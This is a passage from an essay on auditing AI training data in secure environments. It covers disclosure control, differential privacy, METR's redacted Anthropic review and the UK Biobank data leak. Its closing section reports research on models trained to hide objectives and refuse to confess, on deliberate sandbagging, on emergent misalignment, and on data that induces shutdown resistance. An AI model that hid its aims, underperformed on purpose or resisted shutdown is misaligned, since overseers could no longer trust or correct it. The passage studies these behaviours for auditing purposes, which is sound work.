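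Two tables that are each harmless can together expose someone, a problem statisticians call differencing. Suppose an auditor counts the documents from a support forum that mention a suicide attempt, and finds 57. One member of the forum posts under his real name and has asked the developer to delete his posts. To show what the deletion would change, the auditor repeats the count without his posts and gets 56. Both numbers are far above any minimum, but anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that this man wrote exactly one post mentioning a suicide attempt.

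Rounding to the nearest five would help here, because 57 and 56 both become 55. But if the counts had been 58 and 57, they would have become 60 and 55, and readers would know that he had written at least one such post.

A checker who sees only the second table can't spot the problem, so the service has to keep a record of everything it has released. An audit that produces 1,000 counts has 499,500 pairs to compare, and people can also combine three or more counts or use figures from someone else's audit. Software can do much of the comparing. Auditors can also reduce the risk by settling their categories early and not asking for the same count on slightly different groups.

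### Adding random noise

Differential privacy, which the Christchurch Call trials used, also protects against differencing. Its noise has to be large enough to hide everything any one person contributed.

The formal definition compares two datasets that are identical except that one lacks a single person's documents. A method satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results S,

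P(result in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the person),

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. If ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the person's documents were there. A smaller ε gives more protection.

For a count, the program usually draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. A number called the scale determines how widely the noise spreads:

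scale = (the most documents one person can account for) / ε.

The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale. If one person may account for 50 documents and ε is 1, the scale is 50 and the standard deviation is about 71. About 95% of the time, the noise changes the count by less than 150.

A count of 12,000 is still useful after the noise is added, because it will usually come out between 11,850 and 12,150. A count of 30 becomes useless, since it will usually come out between −120 and 180 and has a 27% chance of being negative. The forum counts of 57 and 56 would also be useless, which is the purpose of the method.

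The total ε is the privacy budget mentioned earlier. If the auditor wants ten counts from a budget of 1, the simplest approach gives each count an ε of 0.1, and the standard deviation rises to about 707. With 100 counts it is about 7,070, and even the count of 12,000 is of little use. More careful accounting reduces the noise somewhat.

Differential privacy is also hard to apply to a web crawl. Limiting each person to 50 documents requires identifying which documents concern whom. A forum may store user names, but most web pages have no such label, and a person's details can appear on hundreds of pages that other people wrote. The noise doesn't protect trade secrets either. If 35% of a developer's data is computer code, a noisy figure will still be very close to 35%.

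Counts of rare items are often the reason for the audit, and the auditor has to rely on minimum-count rules and a checker's judgement for them.

### Quotations and lists of sources

Statistical offices wrote their rules for tables, but an auditor may also want to quote a passage to show readers what "abusive" or "medical" meant in practice. A minimum count doesn't help there, because a quotation comes from a single document. Removing the author's name isn't enough either, since anyone could find the source by pasting the words into a search engine.

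Green and colleagues found relatively few guidelines for checking text, and they advise services that offer text data to write their own guidelines and share them. One workable rule for an audit would allow a quotation if the author agrees, or if the page is still public and gives no private details about anyone. Otherwise the auditor would paraphrase, and a regulator could see the original. Readers have to take more on trust when they read paraphrases, as in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI limited the number of quotations.

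A site with 4,000 pages may be one person's blog, so when checking a list of websites with page counts, the checker needs to apply the minimum to the number of people behind each site, not the number of pages. A full list with exact counts would also reveal much about how the developer put together its training data. The auditor could instead give the counts in broad bands, such as "over a million pages", or name sites in advance and report only whether the data includes them.

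Some existing rules would make an audit impossible. Testa and colleagues forbid any output that someone could use to track the performance of an individual organisation. That may be sensible for hospitals that share their patients' records, but an audit of a developer is meant to report on an individual organisation.

### Trained models

An auditor might train a classifier on documents inside the environment, such as one that recognises abusive posts, and want to reuse it in the next audit. Checkers can't inspect a model as they would a table. Reel, Cole and Jefferson explain that even a simple AI model is usually too big for a person to view easily, and that nobody can tell by looking at it whether it reveals personal data. Outsiders may be able to extract that data by querying the model. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities*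 (2021) found that environments relied partly on manual checks that were "likely not fit for purpose".

Reel and colleagues worked on GRAIMATTER, an eight-month British project that wrote recommendations for releasing models. GRAIMatter (2022) divides these into measures to take before a project, during it and at release. There are five main ones:

1. Researchers describe the risks of the model when they apply for approval.
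2. They train it with software that restricts the settings most likely to store personal data.
3. Before release, staff attack the model as an outside hacker would.
4. If a model isn't safe to release, the environment considers other controls.
5. Researchers, staff and approval boards all get new training.

SACRO-ML is a software package for the technical steps of checking a model. It runs simulated attacks on a finished model, as *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes. It can also assess some risks before training starts, so that researchers don't spend computing time on a model they will never be able to take out of the environment.

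The VISTA toolkit gives decision-makers a procedure that runs from the researcher's first application to the last checks before export. Staff use it alongside SACRO-ML. The VISTA project received £393,725, according to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related system that sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, so that riskier models get more checking.

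Simulated attacks are a better check than inspecting the model, but a model can pass because the attacks were weak, like the membership inference methods described earlier that need little computation. Green and colleagues write that experts can agree on which models are definitely safe or unsafe, but that most models probably fall in between. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* still calls such checking "very much a specialist activity".

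UK LLC, the health research environment that also excludes free text, avoids the problem by banning the export of all AI models. In its May 2026 policy, it cites possible concerns among participants and the public about data security, disclosure and biased results. It expects to review the policy as the risks become clearer. It also bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained models. A large audit could hardly work under that rule, because auditors need ready-made classifiers and language models to search the data.

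Researchers can train a model with differential privacy to make it safer, but the drawbacks vary a lot. In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI in Sensitive Healthcare Data*, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues tried this on three kinds of model and ran membership inference attacks against each.

| Model | Accuracy score, normal → private | Attack score, normal → private |
|---|---|---|
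| Support vector machine | 0.92 → 0.60 | 0.85 → 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80 → 0.735 | 0.52 → 0.49 |

The noise protected the first model but ruined its accuracy. The second model became less accurate and was still almost as easy to attack. The attack had barely worked on the third model even without the noise.

Hotchkiss and colleagues would rather keep models inside the environment and let outsiders query the models through a controlled service. For an audit, a neutral host could keep the classifier for the next auditor. The first auditor could also take the code and the labelling instructions, which contain none of the developer's documents, and train a new classifier elsewhere.

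A developer can't easily argue that every model trained on its data is too dangerous to release, since it sells access to one itself. But it could fairly object to releasing a particular classifier. Models trained on few examples are more likely to memorise them, and an auditor might have trained the classifier on only a few thousand labelled posts.

### Software and human judgement

SACRO, a tool related to SACRO-ML, checks ordinary statistics. It intercepts the researcher's commands and tests each result against the rules. It can accept the result, accept it after blanking out small numbers, reject it, or pass a request for an exception to a person. It also has the underlying counts, which researchers often forget to supply. Writing in 2024, before such tools were in operation, Green and colleagues expected SACRO to be more consistent than people and suggested using such a tool to replace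 the first of the two checkers for routine results.

Software like this would suit an audit of training data, which can produce thousands of counts in the same format. It could compare every new count with all the earlier ones. But a person would still be needed to recognise that three copies of a novel are harmless, or that a quotation would let a woman's family identify her.

Checkers who rely on their own judgement have reasons to be too strict. People will blame a checker for a leak, but they will rarely hear about a useful table that the checker refused. In an audit, a checker who works for the developer has an even stronger reason to refuse. I would therefore use fixed rules to limit what a checker may withhold from tables, and allow judgement only where it would release more. Fixed rules can't do this for quotations, so the checker's independence matters most there.

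### METR's redacted assessment

A recent assessment of Anthropic illustrates how much a company can hold back when it controls the outputs. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with staff so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data.

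Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusion, which was that most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

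Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Three weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given similar reasons for keeping some safety information private, saying it might help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". An audit of training data would consist largely of training information.

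Anthropic's reason has some merit. Evidence about what makes AI research faster could help rivals speed up their own, and many people who worry about AI would not want that. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what readers of a public version can miss. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk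 of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had at least secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor points. Under those terms, though, a company could have blocked a harsher review.

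METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards from "opaque judgment", partly because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

Withholding evidence is less of a problem for some findings about training data than for others. If the auditor and the developer have agreed on how to count pirated books, the count is informative even when the titles stay secret. A judgement such as "the developer's filtering was inadequate" is much less informative without the evidence behind it.

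### Who should check an audit's results

The checkers should work for a neutral host or a regulator. The developer should still have a say, because it knows best which details would help a competitor. Statistical services have a similar arrangement with data owners who want to see results before release. Green and colleagues recommend that these owners only advise, and that they meet a strict deadline. If an owner wants a veto because it has special knowledge, the checkers should be trained in that knowledge instead.

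A developer could likewise explain its trade secrets to the checkers before the audit begins. It would then have perhaps five working days to comment on each result, and the checkers would decide whether to release it. ICODA's rule that results leave only when all reviewers agree would be a mistake here, because a single reviewer from the developer could block any result.

The developer's comments should also be limited to confidentiality. ICODA offers a second review for results that might be controversial, and the organisation that supplied the data can take part. Green and colleagues advise against checking quality unless it affects confidentiality, and note that government departments can be sensitive about what researchers write about them. A developer would have at least as much reason to be sensitive.

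Independent checkers may still be too cautious, and the way they are paid can make this worse. Green and colleagues warn that outside contractors might reject all but the best requests in order to process as many as possible. Paying them for their time instead of the number of requests they process would remove that incentive.

Requiring the checkers to give written reasons makes it harder to withhold results without justification. They would name the permitted reason for withholding each result, explain what harm its release would do, and say whether a rounded or reworded version could be released. A developer that called its number of pirated books a trade secret would have to explain how a competitor could use the number. But a developer could get away with a vague explanation unless someone can overrule it, and the outside arbiter proposed earlier should do that. Appeals take time, and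 a developer could contest a hundred passages to delay an embarrassing report. The auditor should be able to publish the undisputed parts while the arbiter considers the rest.

Marking redactions takes less work than any other remedy and is the easiest for a developer to accept. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what the public report left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the omissions had affected the conclusions. The missing material stays secret, as it does with the statement at the top of the Hugging Face report.

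An outsider who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can judge whether the cuts were fair. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave METR both drafts of that report. When METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, it had seen some of the non-public evidence but did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Because access alone doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the omissions, an audit agreement should explicitly assign that task.

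The auditor and the developer can avoid many of these disputes by registering the wording of findings before the search. They write sentences with blanks, such as "Of the 10,000 books on the list, ___ appear in the pretraining data." The checkers approve each sentence for every number that could fill the blank, and the auditor publishes it whatever the number turns out to be. Nobody knows the results yet, so the developer can't object to one because it is embarrassing. If the developer rejects a sentence, the auditor can publish the rejected sentence.

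For planned counts, this seems the strongest remedy, and it takes little effort. It doesn't cover unexpected findings, such as the forged records in the Hugging Face investigation. Independent checkers would still have to review those, with written reasons for their decisions and a way to appeal.

Some findings may stay secret even then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts Anthropic's redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but suggests that Congress should subpoena the full version. Auditors could prepare for such a demand by giving a regulator a commitment to their complete report, like the one for a dataset, on the day they finish it.

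## How secure research environments have failed

For more than four years, UK Biobank, a British health study of 500,000 volunteers, did not check results before researchers took them off its secure platform. In April 2026 it learned that people were offering volunteers' records for sale on a Chinese shopping site. A committee set up by its board investigated and was unusually open in its report about which safeguards failed and what it could not find out.

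### The listings on Xianyu

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health, gave biological samples and agreed to let researchers around the world use their health records. Before sharing the data, UK Biobank removes names, addresses and NHS numbers and gives each volunteer a code.

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, an Alibaba marketplace where people sell to each other. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), staff then reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone can download for free. Three seemed to offer the records of individual volunteers.

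The first listing advertised records on all 500,000 people, including their diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, got screenshots from the seller, and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher reported that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. The third listing led to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher blamed a temporary employee who had also used a registered researcher's account.

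For the second listing, volunteers' codes in a screenshot pointed to a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The Beijing team approached the seller and concluded that the data on offer wasn't theirs. UK Biobank examined a copy and found that it had supplied that dataset to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how codes from the Beijing project got into the screenshot.

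On 25 April, after the story broke, another anonymous researcher accused a Chinese company that teaches data analysis of misusing UK Biobank records. Staff couldn't tie the sample they received to any project, but they traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University.

### How the records left the platform

Since August 2024, UK Biobank has blocked downloads of nearly all the files it supplies. Researchers still needed to publish their results, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. Someone could open a supplied table, alter it, save it as a new file and download it. UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings did something like this. Its rules and training forbade it, but nobody looked at the files.

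UK Biobank says that it follows the Five Safes. Under safe outputs, it says that it reviews researchers' publications, which it can do only after the results have left the research environment. Green and Ritchie's warning about organisations that call themselves "Five Safes compliant" fits this case well, because UK Biobank listed a measure under each of the five headings but had no airlock, where results are checked before release.

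UK Biobank also knew that its platform had no output check. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until it had one, but the volunteers' other records stayed on. The check was missing partly because of cost. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it was buying an automated system instead.

Other controls failed too. The company that runs the platform checks for unusual downloads only after they have happened. UK Biobank also paid a contractor to search the internet and the dark web for its data, and had other ways of detecting exposed records. None of these flagged the listings. The independent risk expert the committee appointed wrote that without the tip, UK Biobank might never have found out.

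### What the committee could not confirm

Most of this account comes from the hospitals. UK Biobank could check which project had received a dataset, but not who had used an account or whether the hospitals had found every copy. It has obtained the platform's access logs back to mid-2024 and expects to take some time to review them. The committee warns that the logs may be incomplete, and it doesn't know the sellers' standing or motives, or who stood to gain.

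It is equally hard to know whether anyone bought the records. On 23 April a government minister told MPs that the vendor did not believe anyone had bought from the three listings (Murray 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). But Xianyu doesn't deliver data, and some sellers mentioned a separate cloud storage service. A buyer and seller who met on Xianyu could have completed the deal elsewhere, where Alibaba might not have seen it. UK Biobank's contractor obtained volunteers' records connected with the third listing.

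The committee wasn't independent of the organisation it was examining. Three of its five members chaired UK Biobank committees, including the one that reviews applications for data. UK Biobank's general counsel was both the committee's secretary and one of the seven executives it interviewed. The report criticises the executives for telling the board too late and taking too long to contact volunteers, and it includes an apology for slow policing of researchers. But it doesn't identify who decided to run the platform without an output check, although UK Biobank had already ranked the loss or exposure of data as its highest strategic risk.

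Staff logged the incident within an hour of the tip and a response team met within the next hour, but the full board heard about it only a week later. The platform stayed open for nine days, until UK Biobank closed it on 23 April at the government's request.

### The nine recommendations

The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted all of them:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about incidents within 24 hours.
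2. Gather contact details for all volunteers, and be able to write to everyone on the same day.
3. Hire outsiders to review the security of UK Biobank's own systems.
4. Review how it approves and monitors researchers, and consider tougher penalties.
5. Set up a security team that looks for misuse and exposed data.
6. Make researchers delete the copies they hold, and audit whether they have.
7. Install an airlock, with people checking files at first and software later.
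8. Commission research, with other health studies, into how easily someone could identify a volunteer.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board will accept.

Only the airlock recommendation deals directly with the export. The committee expects that, with a check in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". That is probably right for a table of 500,000 people, but a researcher could still photograph a few records on the screen. None of the nine recommendations mentions shared logins, although two of the three listings apparently began with one. The fourth recommendation might lead to new rules about them.

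An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the recommendations strong enough and said the most important change was the move to the platform. But UK Biobank had made that move in 2024, and the sellers' data came from the platform. The same expert defended worldwide access, saying that discoveries about cancer, heart disease and dementia depend on the study's scale and on researchers everywhere being able to use it. Murray made a similar case to MPs, pointing out that volunteers had explicitly agreed to worldwide sharing. An output check is compatible with worldwide access, because a scientist in Canada can use the platform without taking anyone's records off it.

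In July the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance on genetic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). It focuses on the Five Safes framework, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework, so the guidance will help only if it also sets out what each element requires.

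### A closure of more than six months

When UK Biobank closed the platform, it stopped every running analysis and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them to expect access again in early May. In a message to volunteers, its chief executive, Rory Collins, promised a strict limit on the size of exported files, daily monitoring of exports, and an automated check by about the end of the year.

The dates kept moving later. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) told researchers over the summer that a phased reopening would start in September, but that they could not download any results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and the automated check by early 2027. An annex to the committee's report puts the automated check between April and June 2027.

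UK Biobank sets three conditions for access in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must be satisfied, and each project and institution must have completed its training, annual reports and data deletion. On 22 October, Collins announced that a security firm had confirmed the platform met the requirements. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December to hear about the "staged reopening". UK Biobank has also stopped taking applications for new projects and hopes to resume in late 2026.

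The delay was itself a failure for the researchers. By early May, some had reported missed or threatened deadlines for theses, conference papers and funded work. UK Biobank extended every project by six months, but the closure has lasted longer. Even after the platform reopens, a doctoral student could finish an analysis but be unable to export the results. The thousands of researchers who had followed the rules lost access along with the few institutions under investigation.

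Once UK Biobank had lost track of what data was leaving its research environment, it had little choice but to suspend all projects. If it had built a manual check on exports earlier, even a slow one, it could have suspended only the suspected projects.

### Copies outside the platform

Researchers had accidentally put some volunteers' records on the internet well before April. Scientific journals often require authors to publish their analysis code, and some authors uploaded data files along with it to sites such as GitHub, where anyone could copy them without UK Biobank's knowledge. The Guardian reported on this in March 2026. UK Biobank posted a reply, which its *The world’s most comprehensive biomedical dataset* describes as addressing claims about the consequences of these unintended uploads.

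That month the health privacy group medConfidential sent questions for UK Biobank's board. Its *Consolidated Biobank questions* (2026) says that UK Biobank had admitted losing control of its dataset. According to the group, UK Biobank had no effective way to contact the researchers responsible and had to send legal requests to the websites hosting the files. The group asked how the board's earlier assurances could have been true. In its report, the committee accepts that the copies are a problem and promises to reduce them, but it doesn't examine what the board had been told.

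The uploads were possible because UK Biobank had sent out copies of its data for 12 years. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the rules changed in 2024. About 700 have not confirmed that they deleted the data, though their contracts have ended. Another 200 or so have exemptions from the download ban. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit deletion, and the committee now wants it to use that right.

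A secure platform can't protect copies that the custodian has already given out. In an audit of training data, the developer and the auditor should therefore agree on the environment before anyone receives a file. The order requiring OpenAI to give a complete GPT-4 training dataset to the authors' lawyers created the same kind of risk. Such a copy needs a deletion date and someone to confirm the deletion.

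### Identifying people without their names

The Guardian also tested whether removing names protected volunteers. It used a few facts about one volunteer, who had agreed to help, to match that person to a set of records. UK Biobank replies that it knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a volunteer without that person's cooperation.

The volunteer gave the Guardian permission and the facts it needed, but a relative, an employer or an ex-partner might already know the same facts and not need the volunteer's cooperation. Someone who looked up a neighbour would also have no reason to tell UK Biobank, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. The committee concedes that research on the risk lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", which is why it recommended more research.

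Australia had a clearer failure of this kind in August 2016, when its health department published medical billing records for about a tenth of the population, with patients' names removed and doctors' identity numbers encrypted. Within weeks, researchers at the University of Melbourne worked out how to reverse the encryption, and the department withdrew the data. The researchers later showed that someone who knew a few facts about a patient, such as the dates of operations or of children's births, could find that patient's record. Two of them, Culnane and Rubinstein, later co-wrote the critique of the Five Safes described earlier. In 2018 Australia's privacy commissioner found that the department had unintentionally broken privacy law.

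In both cases the custodian had removed what it thought would identify people. UK Biobank also leaves out unedited free text and rare occupations, and normally gives a volunteer's location only to within a kilometre. A custodian can't leave the free text out of a web crawl, because the crawl is nearly all free text. Removing the user name from a forum post about a rare cancer still leaves the hospital, the dates and the children's ages, which could identify the writer.

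### The same faults in an audit of training data

| Safeguard that failed | What happened | Sign | The same fault in an audit | Control that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Unregistered staff used colleagues' logins | An anonymous tip | An accredited linguist lends her login to a friend at a rival developer | Identity checks during sessions as well as at login |
| Outputs | Someone saved volunteers' records as results | Records for sale | An auditor exports 50,000 licensed articles as "search results" | An airlock where a checker examines every file |
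| Outputs | Researchers published data with their code | Files on public code sites | An auditor's published search code includes a folder of sample pages | A check of the whole package before publication |
| Settings | Institutions kept downloaded copies | Missing confirmations of deletion | An auditing firm keeps excerpts after its report | A register of every excerpt, and inspection of the firm's storage |
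| Settings | Access logs may have gaps | Investigators can't reconstruct events | Nobody can tell who opened the filter settings | Daily copies of the logs, held by a neutral host |
| Data | Outsiders could match nameless records to people | A successful match | Readers trace an anonymous quotation to its author | A tester who tries to identify people before release |
| Response to a breach | The whole platform closed for months | Missed deadlines | A suspected leak halts the audit until the model is out of date | Suspension of the suspect alone, with a time limit |

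Two failures described earlier damaged the research without leaking any data. OpenAI's engineers erased search results, and the Facebook dataset lacked half its US users. A security team looking for stolen data would have noticed neither problem. The auditors need their own ways to detect such faults, including the nightly backup and the test searches for known documents.

Shared logins are hard to stop with technology alone. UK Biobank's platform now requires a second proof of identity at login, but a researcher who lends a password can also pass on a code. A guard who checks photo ID at the door of a locked room would stop this. For a remote desktop, the host could make short, unannounced video calls and check whether one account is connecting from two cities. The access agreement should also let the host interview the auditing firm's staff and examine their devices after a suspected breach.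 Otherwise the host would have to rely on the firm to report on its own employees, as UK Biobank relied on the hospitals.

UK Biobank traced the listings because its analysts could link the codes in a leaked table to a particular project. Web pages have no such codes, but a neutral host could plant invented pages among them, different ones for each audit team, and regularly search the internet for their wording. The host would have to keep a sealed list of the invented pages so that the auditors could exclude them from their counts and from their check of the developer's commitment.

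Planted pages would reveal only large thefts. If the host planted 300 among a billion documents, someone who stole 1,000 documents at random would have about a 0.03% chance of taking even one planted page. The host should therefore put most of them in small, valuable collections, such as dangerous material or text licensed from a single publisher.

The logs also need testing. Before the audit starts, the host could open 20 files and run 20 searches, record the time of each, and then check whether all 40 events appear in the logs. If UK Biobank had done this regularly, it would have known about any gaps before it needed the logs.

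The two settings differ most in who benefits from a closure. UK Biobank exists to support research, so closing the platform hurt both UK Biobank and the researchers. A developer under audit might welcome a closure. It could treat a lost notebook as a serious breach, cut off access and call for a review with no end date. The neutral host should decide on any suspension, limit it to the people or files involved, and give written reasons within a few days. The auditor's deadline should be extended by the length of the suspension, and the auditor should be free to publish any results that have already passed the output check.

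## What the data can reveal about the model's behaviour

An auditor can search all of the genuine training data and publish accurate counts without learning how the model behaves, mainly because, as Cen and Alur explain, the same data can produce many different models. A model's behaviour also depends on its design, the learning algorithm and the developer's settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights. Two models trained on identical files can differ in accuracy and in how fairly they treat different groups. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors often can't determine a system's behaviour from its training data alone, and should at least be able to send questions to the finished model.

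For the same reason, they doubt that strict rules about the contents of training data would work, because a developer can usually follow such a rule and still produce a harmful model. They do see some value in examining the data. If a group of people rarely appears in it, for example, the auditor knows where to test for bias.

Their argument is about proof, but an auditor who only needs a good lead may get one from the data, as a 2025 experiment suggests.

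### The hidden-objective experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a contest between teams. A "red team" trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and not to reveal it. The aim was to exploit known biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during post-training. Four other teams then tried to discover the aim.

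*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded, and that only those three could examine the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that their success "relied heavily" on samples of the data.

The experiment doesn't show how much the data alone contributed. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, the losing team could only send the model questions, so it lacked the weights as well as the data. There was also only one such team. The training data was unusually informative because it included documents that described the behaviour. A developer whose model picked up a bad aim by accident would have no such documents.

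Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark for AI investigators. They trained copies of a 70-billion-weight model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing, which gave 56 models in total. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

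None of the tools gave the agent the training data. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which gave the model the openings of many different texts to continue, raised this to 58%. It worked best on models trained on documents, probably because they continued the openings with text similar to those documents. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. One model, which gave Anthropic researchers only praise, wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this helped the agent work out the behaviour.

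In both cases the agent was recovering traces of the training data from the model. An auditor with the data could have read it directly. Half of the 6,000 training conversations showed the hidden behaviour, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly have included an example. Real post-training data is much more varied, and an auditor would rarely find a problem so concentrated.

Questioning a model has limits too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues describe a contest in which auditors who could only question the models could not identify the ones that were deliberately doing badly on tests. The minimum access that Cen and Alur recommend would therefore not be enough for every audit.

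### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a model trained this way starts praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

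An auditor reading the 6,000 examples would have noticed the security flaws, perhaps with an ordinary code scanner, and warned that the model might write unsafe software, but nothing in the examples mentions dictators. A scanner that checked only the code would have given the same result for the security-course version, which did much less harm.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that subtle errors did slightly more damage than absurd ones. In mixtures of good and bad examples, the model began to misbehave when 25% of the health answers were wrong or 75% of the code was bad. Ten random answers from that health mixture would include a wrong one about 94% of the time, though the reader would need to know enough medicine to recognise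 it.

With only 5% bad examples, the models still passed the behavioural tests, but an internal pattern that the researchers associated with toxic characters had already become more active. An auditor who could see inside the models might therefore have had a warning that they would not have got from the models' answers or a quick reading of the data.

The order of training matters as well. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then passed the standard tests almost perfectly, but it still gave a substantial number of harmful answers to two of the eight test questions when its instructions resembled those in the insecure-code data. An auditor who saw the good examples might have assumed they had fixed the model.

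Harmless data can also have odd effects. Training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a fair objection to such experiments, that developers don't normally train on one narrow subject and researchers should mix in ordinary data. But at least one commercial model has had a similar problem. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach it business skills had made it more dishonest.

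### How well people predict behaviour from data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) reported that case in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* and also tested how well people can predict such effects. They used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Each dataset was meant to look ordinary but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. A model trained on one dataset of everyday questions and answers responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

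Machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and chose which of the eight listed behaviours they expected each one to cause. Ye and colleagues excluded four researchers who failed an attention check, leaving 21 researchers and 168 predictions.

| Counted as correct | Guessing | Researchers | A leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

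The first row overstates how well the AI model did, because when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause. In the second row, which is a better comparison, the AI model still did much better than the people. However, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor leading AI models can effectively spot such signals in training data.

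The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in most trials they looked only at the ten examples shown by default. An auditor with a week might do better, but wouldn't have a list of eight possible answers and would be reading far more than 150 examples.

The same experiment partly supports both sides of the argument about data and behaviour. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets had their intended effect on all five, so the data determined much of the models' behaviour. But some datasets lost their effect when the researchers repeated the training, which is the kind of variation Cen and Alur describe. The most surprising datasets were also less likely to have their intended effect on other models.

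For now, an auditor could have an AI model read the post-training data and list possible side effects, then test the finished model for each. If a prediction were wrong, the auditor would lose only the time spent testing it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a preference from data that has no visible connection with it. The basic experiment has four steps:

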